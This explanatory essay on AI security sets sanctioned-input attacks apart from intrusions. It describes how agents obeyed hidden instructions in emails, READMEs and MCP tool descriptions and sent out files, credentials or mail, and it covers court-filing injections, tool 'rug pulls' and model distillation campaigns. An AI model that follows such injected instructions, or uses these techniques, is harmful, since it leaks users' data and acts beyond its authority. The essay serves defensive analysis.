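# Attacks Through Permitted Inputs and Attacks by Unauthorized Access in AI Security

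## Intrusion, permission and the inputs an AI system reads

Computer security protects information, and the machines that store and process it, from people who would misuse them. Its best-known adversary is the intruder, who gets into a system without permission. Many of its tools, such as passwords, firewalls and alerts for unusual logins, are meant to keep intruders out or detect them once they are in.

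An attacker can often use an AI system to do harm just by writing something the system is meant to read, such as an email, a web page or a road sign. In a *sanctioned-input attack*, the attacker does only what they have permission to do, and the harm comes from how the system handles the content. In an *intrusion*, the attacker gains access to a system, an account or a data store without permission. People disagree about how much this difference should affect what counts as an attack, what an organization defends first and who has to fix the weakness.

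Between 2018 and 2020, law and policy writers distinguished attacks through permitted inputs from attacks by unauthorized access. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) asked whether anti-hacking law covers people who only fool a model. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) and *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020) told policymakers that fooling a model doesn't require a break-in. The distinction became pressing once AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a browser, came into wide use.

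### Harms and permissions

Security specialists sort harms by the property that a system loses. For example, a company's payroll file loses confidentiality if a stranger reads it, integrity if someone raises a salary in it without permission, and availability if the payroll clerk cannot open it on payday. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, part of the law on federal agencies' computers, defines confidentiality as preserving "authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", integrity as guarding against "improper" modification or destruction of information, and availability as ensuring timely and reliable access to it. Integrity here includes authenticity, the assurance that a message comes from its stated sender.

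Writers on AI use "integrity" more broadly, to cover how a system behaves as well as what it stores. Lohn counts an attack as one on integrity if it causes a model to make mistakes, even if no one alters a stored record. In this sense, an attacker who misleads a system into mailing out a secret damages its integrity first and its confidentiality as a result.

Computers enforce permission in stages. *Authentication* establishes who is making a request, *authorization* grants privileges to that person or program, and *access control* applies those privileges to a particular request. The last two terms overlap in official usage. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists authorization as a synonym for access control. One of the clearest of its more than a dozen definitions of access control is "The decision to permit or deny a subject access to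 system objects". The subject may be a person or a program, which matters when programs act on people's behalf.

In the payroll case, authentication happens when the clerk logs in with a password and a code from a phone. Authorization was set up earlier, when an administrator gave payroll clerks the right to read and edit the file. When the clerk clicks on the file, the operating system looks for a permission that matches the clerk, the operation and the file, finds one and opens the file. Someone from marketing who clicks on the same file gets an error message. The operating system doesn't check why the clerk wants the file or who suggested opening it.

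### Official definitions of intrusion

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for people who write internet standards, defines intrusion as an incident in which someone gets into a system or one of its resources without authorization, or tries to. It also records another sense, in which an unauthorized party gets at sensitive information by circumventing a system's protections. That sense includes physical trespass, remote penetration, reverse engineering and codebreaking, so a person who deciphers an intercepted message counts as intruding even if they never touched the victim's machine.

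Related terms are also defined by a lack of authorization. Shirey describes intrusion detection as analysing system events to notice attempts at unauthorized access, and NIST defines a hacker as an unauthorized user who gets, or tries to get, into an information system.

But NIST's glossary entry for *intrusion* gives two definitions. One repeats Shirey's wording about unauthorized access, while the other is much looser and covers every attempt to damage a resource's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The looser definition does not depend on permission, so it counts a malicious email to an AI system as an intrusion. Some disagreements over whether such an email is an intrusion are therefore about which definition to use. The definition that requires unauthorized access is better for distinguishing intrusions from attacks through permitted inputs, since the looser one covers nearly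 every attack.

Federal law has never been limited to intrusion either. Congress defined information security as protection from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction", so access is only one of six items. An employee who is allowed to open a customer database but passes its contents to a competitor has made an unauthorized disclosure without breaking in. The U.S. Code also defines an "incident" broadly enough to include a violation of an acceptable-use policy. This text dates from December 2014 and replaced similar earlier provisions, so its breadth is not a response to AI agents.

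The official concept of security therefore already covered more than break-ins. But the word "unauthorized" applies to all six items on the list, so to apply the definition, one has to identify an act that someone lacked permission to do.

Security practice had also moved beyond defending the network perimeter. An executive order by President Biden, printed in the U.S. Code just before these definitions, describes a "zero trust" architecture. Its designers assume that a breach is inevitable or has probably already happened, limit each user and program to the access it needs, and monitor for anomalous or malicious activity. The central operation is still a decision to allow or deny access.

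### Models, context windows, tool calls and agents

A machine-learning *model* is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. When Lohn wrote in 2020, models had anywhere from a few parameters to hundreds of billions. In training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model fits the patterns in example data. Developers then run the model on new inputs, which is called inference. A bank might train a model on past transactions, then run it on new statements to look for fraud. Training picks up whatever patterns the data contain, including unwanted ones, and it doesn't produce a list of rules that a programmer could read and correct.

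A large language model is a model of this kind that takes in text and produces more, a small piece at a time. Its *context window* is the text it can take into account as it does so. The window holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any document the task requires. As a result, current agent designs generally have to combine the developer's trusted instructions with outside data in a single input, according to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The post describes this as a new form of an old problem, the lack of a clear separation between instructions a system should trust and data it should not.

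On its own, a language model only produces text, but it can act through a *tool call*. The model uses an agreed format to write the name of an operation and its details, such as "send mail" with an address and a message. Ordinary software around the model recognizes the format, carries out the operation and puts the result into the context window, where the model can use it in producing its next step.

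An *agent* is a model running in this loop. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools to take a range of discretionary actions. Larger systems contain several sub-agents, and some run with little or no human oversight. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) adds planning and persistent memory to the description. Memory matters for security because an agent may act on input it received weeks earlier.

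NIST also separates the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in authentication, from those that come with having a model inside. The latter include hostile data, which can reach a model in training or in use, backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, and models that pursue the wrong objective. The last of these involves no attacker, so it is neither intrusion nor hostile input.

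### What an AI system takes in

| Input | Example | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | A typed question or order | At the start of a task and during it |
| Documents and messages | An email, a contract, a calendar invitation | When the agent opens them |
| Retrieved pages | A search result, an article from a company's internal wiki | When the software looks up material for a task |
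| Tool outputs | A database's reply, a program's error message | After a tool call |
| Sensor data | A camera image, a sound recording | While the system is operating |
| Training data | Web text, labelled photographs | Before release, and again at any retraining |

Outsiders write much of what an AI system reads, including its training data. Calo and colleagues describe how developers may build large training sets by taking every picture that an image search returns for a category, or by asking online volunteers to label a collection. To train a model to predict text, a developer may record what people type next on their keyboards. None of these contributors needs an account on the developer's machines.

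The boundary between training and use is also less firm than it looks in the table. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes a typical system in which developers keep adjusting the model, continuously or at intervals, with data from its daily operation. In such a system, a message the model processes today may help shape its parameters next month.

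Attacks are named for what the hostile material does. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the model and indirect when the attacker puts it in content the model later reads. An *evasion attack* alters an input so that a trained model misreads it. For example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a car's vision system mistake it for something else. *Poisoning* corrupts the data a model learns from or retrieves its answers from.

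### One email to an office assistant

Suppose a company gives each employee an AI assistant that can read their inbox, open their files and send mail in their name. The company's administrators approved all of these powers, and the assistant would be of little use without them. Every morning, one employee asks their assistant to go through the new messages and deal with the routine ones.

Overnight, an outsider sends this employee an email. The outsider has no account at the company, has stolen no password and knows of no bug in its software. The sender's address is genuine, and the company's mail server accepts the message as it would one from a customer or job applicant. But part of the email is meant for the assistant rather than the employee, with instructions to find a certain file and send it to an address outside the company. In the morning, the assistant reads the inbox, including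 this email, and sends the file.

Real products have had this weakness. Chhabra and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that became public in mid-2025. An email containing specially written text could cause Copilot to send sensitive data to an attacker, even if the email's recipient clicked on nothing.

Government testers at NIST's CAISI have also measured how often such attempts succeed. They used AgentDojo, a framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that gives an agent a legitimate task in a simulated setting and places a hostile instruction in the data. The agent ran on a Claude model from October 2024. In a simulated office workspace, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks.

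Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. Across five hostile goals, one of which involved emailing out the user's five largest files, the average rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when the testers made 25 attempts at each goal. The model is long out of date, and its percentages are no guide to those of current models. But an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, still means little without knowing how many tries the attacker had and whether the attacker adapted to the target.

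In the office example, the harm is clear because a confidential file has left the company, but the unauthorized act is harder to identify. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces a US government definition of access as the "ability and means to communicate with or otherwise interact with a system". By that definition, the outsider had access to the company's mail system, but the company gives that access to everyone. The assistant had permission to open the file and send mail. Yet the outsider now holds a document that nobody at the company agreed to release, which looks very much like the result of an intrusion.

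Whether a company calls the episode a break-in affects what it does next. If it does, it will look for the security hole the outsider used, and there may not be one. If it decides instead that the assistant mishandled a legitimate message, it has to work out what an assistant may do based on a stranger's message, and whether one program should be able to read mail from strangers, open private files and send information outside the company.

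## When is an input channel sanctioned?

The office assistant's case is hard to classify partly because "authorized" can describe either the way the email arrived, which the company allowed, or the release of the file, which it didn't.

It helps to ask three separate questions:

1. Writing: did the people who control the channel allow this person to put content into it?
2. Reading: did the people who built or configured the system mean it to take in content from there?
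3. Effect: did the people responsible for the file, money or machine in question agree to what happened to it?

A channel is sanctioned for a particular writer if that writer is permitted to write to it and the system is permitted to read it. In a sanctioned-input attack, both conditions are met, but the input has an effect that was not permitted. This effect distinguishes the attack from ordinary use. For example, a customer's email and a hostile one reach the assistant through the same sanctioned channel, but only the hostile one leads to something the company never agreed to.

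The answers can differ because different people decide them, often years apart. In the office example, a mail administrator decided who may send messages, whoever configured the assistant decided what it reads, and the file's owner decides who may have the file. In another case, an employee borrows a colleague's password to ask the assistant for the holiday calendar. The employee has no permission to write from that account but receives only information that all staff may see. A vandal who tapes over a stop sign has no permission to alter it, though a car's cameras are meant to read it. A laser can trigger a voice assistant through a microphone that its makers designed to pick up sound rather than light.

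Nearly every attack has an unsanctioned effect, so the effect does little to distinguish one kind of attack from another. The hard cases are about whether writing to the channel or reading from it was sanctioned.

### Permission to write and rules about content

In July 2026, a man representing himself in a lawsuit against a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut filed a motion with a hidden message. It was an instruction in 3-point white type for any AI model reading the document to agree with it, as Koebler reported in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026). Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed odd blank spaces while reading the docket on paper, according to *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha. The judge warned the plaintiff in writing and set a hearing. The plaintiff then hid more text in another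 filing, and did it again on the morning of the hearing. He told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke.

*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length a Connecticut decision about a plaintiff who hid instructions to AI tools in court filings. As a party to the case, the plaintiff had the right to file documents electronically. But Connecticut's rules require everyone who files to certify good faith, and the judge found that the hidden instructions violated that certification. He found that the state's new court rule on AI didn't apply, because it covers people who file unchecked AI output, such as invented cases, and not people who manipulate the input to other people's tools. He relied instead on the court's inherent authority and the duty of candor. The offence was concealing the instructions,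 since the judge wrote that the plaintiff was free to address AI readers in plain, visible words.

So the plaintiff had permission to write in the channel but not to write what he did. Almost every channel has rules about content. Mail providers forbid phishing, and websites forbid abusive comments. If breaking such a rule were enough to make a channel unsanctioned, hardly any attack would come through a sanctioned one, and the category would be useless. The test for writing therefore has to be about access. When a definition of sanctioned-input attacks requires everything the attacker does to be permitted, it means that the attacker gets into nothing that was closed to them. They may still have broken a promise, a contract or a law.

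Whether an AI system would read the filing depends on which recipients used AI. The judge wrote that his court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had no effect on any ruling, and "the wrong lies in the attempt". But the company's lawyers also received the filing, and many lawyers now run incoming documents through AI tools. Harris Beach Murtha explains that software that extracts text from a PDF takes every character, whatever its size or color. The filing was therefore an attempted sanctioned-input attack on any AI tool the company's lawyers used. With respect to the court, it was only misconduct by a litigant, because no AI system there reviewed filings.

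In an email to Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, the plaintiff argued that the abuse was "difficult to identify" because only two outcomes were possible. Either no AI was reading the filings, and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI was reading them and the text would confirm it. His argument leaves out the outcome he wrote the text to produce, in which an AI tool gives a lawyer or clerk a slanted summary and they don't notice.

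As a sanction, the judge took away the plaintiff's permission to write in that channel. He now has to file on paper, in person, at the clerk's office. This also prevents him from hiding white text in his filings, since a printer puts no ink on the page for it.

In a similar case in Brazil, the court did have an AI reader. On May 12, 2026, a labor court in Parauapebas punished two lawyers for hiding a command in a petition. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* calls the decision the country's first public precedent for punishing the practice. According to Marques's *Prompt injection*, all of Brazil's labor courts use an AI system named Galileo to help draft rulings, and Galileo detected the command. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* puts the lawyers' fine at about $16,000. The lawyers were plainly allowed to submit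 text through this channel, and Galileo was plainly meant to read it. The attack failed because the software flagged it. A technical note from a Brazilian judicial body, CIJMG (2026), attributes invented citations to negligence but treats hidden prompts as deliberate fraud on the court. As in Connecticut, the wrong was the deceit, and nobody suggests that the lawyers had no right to file.

### Who is writing

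Permission to write belongs to a person rather than an address. Suppose an attacker steals the password to a supplier's mailbox and uses it to email a company's AI office assistant, asking for a confidential file. The company allows the supplier to write to the assistant, but neither the company nor the supplier allowed the attacker to write as the supplier. The assistant is still meant to read the message, and the company still hasn't agreed to release the file. The case combines an intrusion into the mailbox with hostile input that the assistant then mishandles. Changing the supplier's password ends the intrusion but leaves the assistant just as likely to obey the next hostile email. The attacker needed the stolen password only if the assistant would have refused the same request from a stranger.

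The same hostile text can also come from writers with different permissions. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that install software by following a README, the file that introduces a project and explains its setup. They added instructions to send out private files, and a commercially deployed agent complied in up to 85% of trials. They describe three ways an attacker can get such text in front of an agent.

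- The attacker publishes a project of their own and promotes it. They can write whatever they like there.
- The attacker proposes a change to someone else's project, and the people who maintain it accept the change without noticing the instructions. Anyone may propose changes, so the attacker has permission to write, and the maintainers publish the text themselves.
- The attacker alters the documentation of a widely used library. Whether they have permission depends on how they do it. A volunteer editor has it, and someone using a maintainer's stolen password doesn't.

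The agent receives the same kind of file each time, so a high success rate in a test like this can't show whether a real attack would also involve an intrusion. A maintainer's approval also offers little protection if maintainers are like the 15 people in Kao and colleagues' user study, none of whom detected the hostile instructions.

### Approval that has gone out of date

Permission can also outlast the reason for giving it. Suppose a system has a list of trusted websites, and the owner of one of them stops paying for its domain name. Someone else buys the name and puts hostile pages at the old address. The buyer owns the domain and may publish what they like there, and the system is still set to read it. This is a sanctioned-input attack, even though the system's designers would be dismayed to learn of it. They meant to trust a publisher, but what they put on the list was an address. (Training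 data collected from old lists of web addresses has the same weakness.)

This problem is harder with tools. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to tools that other people supply. Each tool comes with a description of what it does and what information it needs, and the agent's software puts this description into the model's context window. The security company Invariant Labs showed in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) that the description can contain hostile instructions.

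The company made a fake tool for adding two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a popular coding agent. The tool's description contained instructions to read a file of login credentials and a private key, which can give access to other machines, and to include their contents when using the tool. The agent followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to confirm the action, but the confirmation box didn't show the key that would be sent. In another test, the fake tool's description changed how the agent used an email tool from a separate, trusted supplier. The agent then sent all email to the attacker, whatever recipient the user had named. This attack didn't require the agent to use the adding tool.

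Some MCP software asks the user to approve a tool at installation. But the supplier can later rewrite the tool's description on its own server, so a tool that was harmless when the user approved it can become hostile. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull".

The supplier is allowed to write on its own server, so the question is whether the agent is allowed to read the new description. If the user approved the server, the agent is meant to read whatever description the server currently provides, and the channel is still sanctioned, but approval of a particular text doesn't cover a new one. Most users have probably never thought about which they approved.

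Invariant Labs recommends pinning tool descriptions. The software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the description the user approved, and checks the current description against it before using the tool. If the description has changed, the hashes won't match and the software can refuse to continue. Changing a description that isn't pinned is a sanctioned-input attack, even though the user never approved the new version. If the description is pinned, the attacker has to get around a check that was put there to stop them, which is much closer to intrusion.

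Pinning doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start. The user did approve it, but usually after seeing only a simplified version, so Invariant Labs also wants the software to show users the full text.

### Losing a model by theft and by distillation

The most direct way to take a model is to steal its weights, the trained parameters that a developer keeps in files on its servers. A thief who copies these files can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. In a 2024 report on securing model weights, the research institute RAND catalogued dozens of ways to steal them, from stolen passwords to bribed employees. If an outsider gets in with a stolen password, the answer to all three questions is no. The thief had no permission to enter, nobody designed the storage to take requests from strangers, and the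 developer didn't agree to the loss. This is an intrusion and involves no sanctioned channel. If an employee who has permission to open the files copies them for a rival, that is an unauthorized disclosure instead.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, so it requires no access to the weights. The distiller sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also describes distillers using the strong model to write practice tasks, or to grade answers so that training can reward the good ones. The resulting model has some of the strong model's abilities but is not an exact copy. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic calls the method legitimate. Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*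 (2026) notes that distilling another company's model without permission is called a distillation attack or model extraction attack.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

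In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba's AI lab had used almost 25,000 accounts to distill Claude, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. In its own report that month, Anthropic blamed seven Chinese labs. The table gives Anthropic's June figure for Alibaba and its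 September figures for five labs, with daily averages calculated from these figures.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (June letter) | 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5 | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
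| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so its totals can't be added together. The daily averages are easier to compare than the totals, but DeepSeek's two-week count may cover its busiest period. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much they improved anyone's model.

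Whether the distillers had permission to write depends on how they got access. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It says the labs went through resellers, who run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that gets banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. ASIS International reports that a US House committee also found that Chinese companies kept their access through proxies and resellers. The campaigns in Anthropic's September report also involved stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys (secret codes that identify a paying customer's software), according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's news story.

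Someone with a stolen key has committed an intrusion, just like the attacker with the supplier's mailbox. A fraudulent account is less clear, because the company did issue it, although to someone who lied. Lawyers disagree about whether permission obtained by lying counts as authorization. For sorting attacks, it makes sense to say it doesn't, because Anthropic had decided not to serve these customers, and they used false identities because they knew that. But a distiller who opens an account honestly, in a country where the company sells access, and breaks only a contract term against training rival models does have permission to write. ClawBeat also mentions labs buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which a lab can do without sending Claude any questions.

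The service is meant to read a distiller's questions, however the distiller got in, because it exists to answer questions. Distillation differs from the other cases in how the harm occurs. The office assistant did something it shouldn't have, whereas a model that someone is distilling may answer every question just as its developer would want. Anthropic concede that a typical prompt, such as a request for careful data analysis, may seem benign on its own. A campaign becomes recognizable when tens of thousands of variations on that prompt come from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The damage comes later, when the distiller trains another model on the answers. So even a distiller with a legitimate account isn't quite carrying out a sanctioned-input attack, because the system hasn't mishandled anything.

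A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. The spokesperson said that calling it an attack was a double standard (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The three labs that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

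To some extent the two sides are arguing about different questions. The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. But much of the accusation is about access (false identities, resellers and a regional ban), which a general defence of distillation doesn't address. Nor would proof of fraudulent accounts show that distillation through honest ones is an attack. Anthropic says it identified who was responsible for the February campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. The US agencies' advisory supports the general outline of this account. But Anthropic competes with these labs and argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, so it has an interest in how the public sees the issue.

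The two kinds of loss also need different defences. A developer can protect its weights by letting fewer people and programs reach them, but it can't close a service that customers pay to use. Anthropic have tightened identity checks for the account types that distillers exploited most, such as those for education and security research. They also look for patterns across accounts and limit what a distiller can learn from the answers. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in October that distillers had 90% to 99% less data to harvest in early results, and that the filters might block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Anthropic would need these other measures even if every customer were genuine, because identity checks only deal with people who shouldn't have an account.

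### The cases compared

In this table, a case is clear if it is only a sanctioned-input attack or only an intrusion. It is mixed if it combines permitted and unauthorized steps, if its classification depends on details that vary, or if the harm arises outside the system.

| Case | Allowed to write? | System meant to read? | Effect agreed to? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile email to the office assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Clear: sanctioned-input attack |
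| Hostile README in the attacker's own project | Yes | Yes | No | Clear: sanctioned-input attack |
| Hidden command in the Brazilian petition | Yes | Yes | No | Clear: attempted sanctioned-input attack |
| Hidden text in the Connecticut filing | Yes | Yes for any AI tool the other side used; the court used none | No | Mixed: depends on the reader |
| Hostile message from a stolen account | No | Yes | No | Mixed: intrusion, then hostile input |
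| Hostile pages on a lapsed domain | Yes | Yes, though with the old owner in mind | No | Clear: sanctioned-input attack |
| Tool description changed after approval | Yes | Yes if the user approved the server; no if they approved the text | No | Mixed: depends on the approval |
| Weights stolen by an outsider | No | No | No | Clear: intrusion |
| Distillation through an honest account, against the terms | Yes | Yes | No | Mixed: sanctioned channel, but the harm comes from later use |
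| Distillation through fraudulent accounts or stolen keys | No | Yes | No | Mixed: unauthorized access, then ordinary questions |

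## Why permission checks do not catch these attacks

The company allows outsiders to send email to the office assistant and allows the assistant to read it, but it has not agreed to what the hostile email makes the assistant do. Access control checks each operation separately, so no check covers the combined effect of several permitted operations.

### The access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) described the access matrix, a table general enough to represent almost every access control scheme then in use. Each row belongs to a *domain*, a program or person with a particular set of powers. Each column belongs to a protected object, such as a file or a mailbox. The cell where they meet lists what the domain may do to the object. When a program tries to read a file, the software that manages files checks the cell for that program and file, and refuses if "read" isn't listed.

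Suppose the confidential file in the office example is a contract. The matrix then has these entries, where sending someone an email counts as writing to their mailbox:

| | Employee's inbox | Contract file | Outsider's mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | read | read, write | write |
| Assistant | read | read | write |
| Outsider | write | (nothing) | read |

The attack takes five operations:

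1. The outsider writes to the employee's inbox. The outsider's row has "write" there.
2. The assistant reads the inbox. Its row has "read" there.
3. The assistant reads the contract file, as its row permits.
4. The assistant writes to the outsider's mailbox, with the contract attached. Its row permits this too.
5. The outsider reads their own mailbox.

Every permission check passes, and the outsider now has the text of the contract even though they have no permissions for the contract file.

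This gap is older than AI agents. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives the example of Tom, who lets Dick read a private file but doesn't want Harry to see it. Dick can copy the file and, because he owns the copy, let Harry read it. Dick may not know this has happened. If Harry gave him a text editor with hidden code, the editor can make the copy and give Harry access to it while Dick works. A program that does its advertised job and secretly does something else is called a Trojan horse. The office assistant does much the same as Harry's editor, but it took only an email to make it do so, with no tampering with its code.

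The company could prevent the theft by removing an entry from the assistant's row, either its permission to read contracts or its permission to write to outsiders. But the assistant needs both permissions to answer a client's question about their contract, which is the sort of routine message the employee wanted it to handle. Any row that lets it answer such questions also lets it email a contract to an outsider.

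### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that misused its permissions about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX, along with a statistics file where the compiler recorded which language features people used. To let the compiler update that file, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file where the compiler would write debugging output.

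SYSX also contained the company's billing records. One user entered the name of the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX, so the operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers several repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler can't reject every file in another directory, because users have good reasons to send output to one. It can't reject every file in SYSX either, since some users may have legitimate access to that directory. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare introduced a command that let a program specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's, so that a request to open the billing file on the user's authority would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities,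 and some of those authorities had nothing to do with files.

A *confused deputy* is a program with legitimate authority, induced by someone who lacks that authority to use it on their behalf. Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) breaks this into four conditions. A user lacks some privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. The office attack meets all four. The outsider can't read the contract, the assistant can, the outsider sends an email, and the email causes the assistant to read the contract.

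These conditions are too broad, though. They also fit the compiler writing to the statistics file, which Tymshare wanted it to do whenever a user ran it, and a customer-service agent looking up a customer's order in a database the customer can't open. People use deputies to get things done that they can't do directly. A deputy is confused when it uses its authority for a purpose nobody intended that authority to serve, and an access matrix doesn't record purposes.

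### Capabilities and programs that choose by reading

Hardy's own solution was to use *capabilities*. A capability is a token that a program can't forge, and it both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. Lampson had described capabilities as one way to store the access matrix, in which each program keeps the entries from its own row. (Another way is to keep a column's entries with the object, as an access control list.)

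In a capability system, the compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no token for that file to give the compiler, and typing the file's name would not grant access to it.

Limiting access with tokens also helps an agent if its task is narrow. An employee who only wants a summary of the inbox can give the assistant a token for the inbox only, and then no email can cause the assistant to open a contract stored in the employee's files. But an assistant that deals with routine messages also needs tokens for files and outgoing mail, and nobody knows in advance which ones a message will require.

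Security then depends on how the program chooses among its tokens. Tymshare's programmers fixed this choice when they wrote the compiler, because separate pieces of code wrote the statistics and the debugging output. The assistant's choice depends on the text in its context window, which includes the outsider's email. The outsider has no token for the contract but doesn't need one, because the employee has already given one to the assistant. The compiler mixed up authority from two sources, while the assistant gets all its authority from the employee but also follows the outsider's instructions.

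*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points to two further differences from Hardy's case. An agent's choices are probabilistic, and its authority may have passed through a chain of people, agents and services. In the paper's worked example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorized only reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who is calling, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

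Checking the details of each call closes part of this gap. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three limited which tools an agent could use. None checked the values the model filled in, such as the destination of a payment, against a policy before making the call. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a call that changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's checking program blocked the identical call because the account wasn't on a list of verified accounts. The system's operator supplied the list, so the model couldn't alter it.

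Restricting an action to approved values works when people can list those values in advance. A business can list its few payout accounts, but an office assistant has to write to new customers, and no list of addresses will include them all. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorized and visible from outside, such as ordinary email, if it checks capabilities but ignores the content and quantity of the data.

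David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but on this view they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less damaging. This may prove too pessimistic about future models, but it is a sensible assumption for anyone giving a current model access to confidential files.

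### Rules about where information may go

Access control determines whether a program may open a file. *Information flow control* also restricts where the file's contents may go afterwards. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning observed that most access control mechanisms did not impose this second restriction, and defined security to mean that "no unauthorized flow of information is possible".

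Denning's model puts each object in a security class and specifies which classes may send information to which others. If a program combines medical and financial records, the result may go only to places cleared for both. More generally, any two classes have a lowest class that can receive information from both and a highest class that can send information to both. Mathematicians call this structure a *lattice*.

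Information can also flow without being copied. Denning's example is a program that sets *b* to 0 only if *a* is 0. If *b* started at some other value, anyone who sees *b* afterwards knows whether *a* was 0. Denning calls this an *implicit flow*, and the office attack relies on something similar. The outsider's email caused the assistant to send the message containing the contract, but that message need not include any of the email's text. Software that only tracked copied text would miss this influence.

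The best-known flow rules for secrecy are those of Bell and LaPadula, who developed them in the 1970s. In Sandhu's simplified version, every program and object has a secrecy level, with higher numbers for more secret material:

- A program may read an object only if the program's level is at least as high as the object's.
- A program may write to an object only if the program's level is no higher than the object's.

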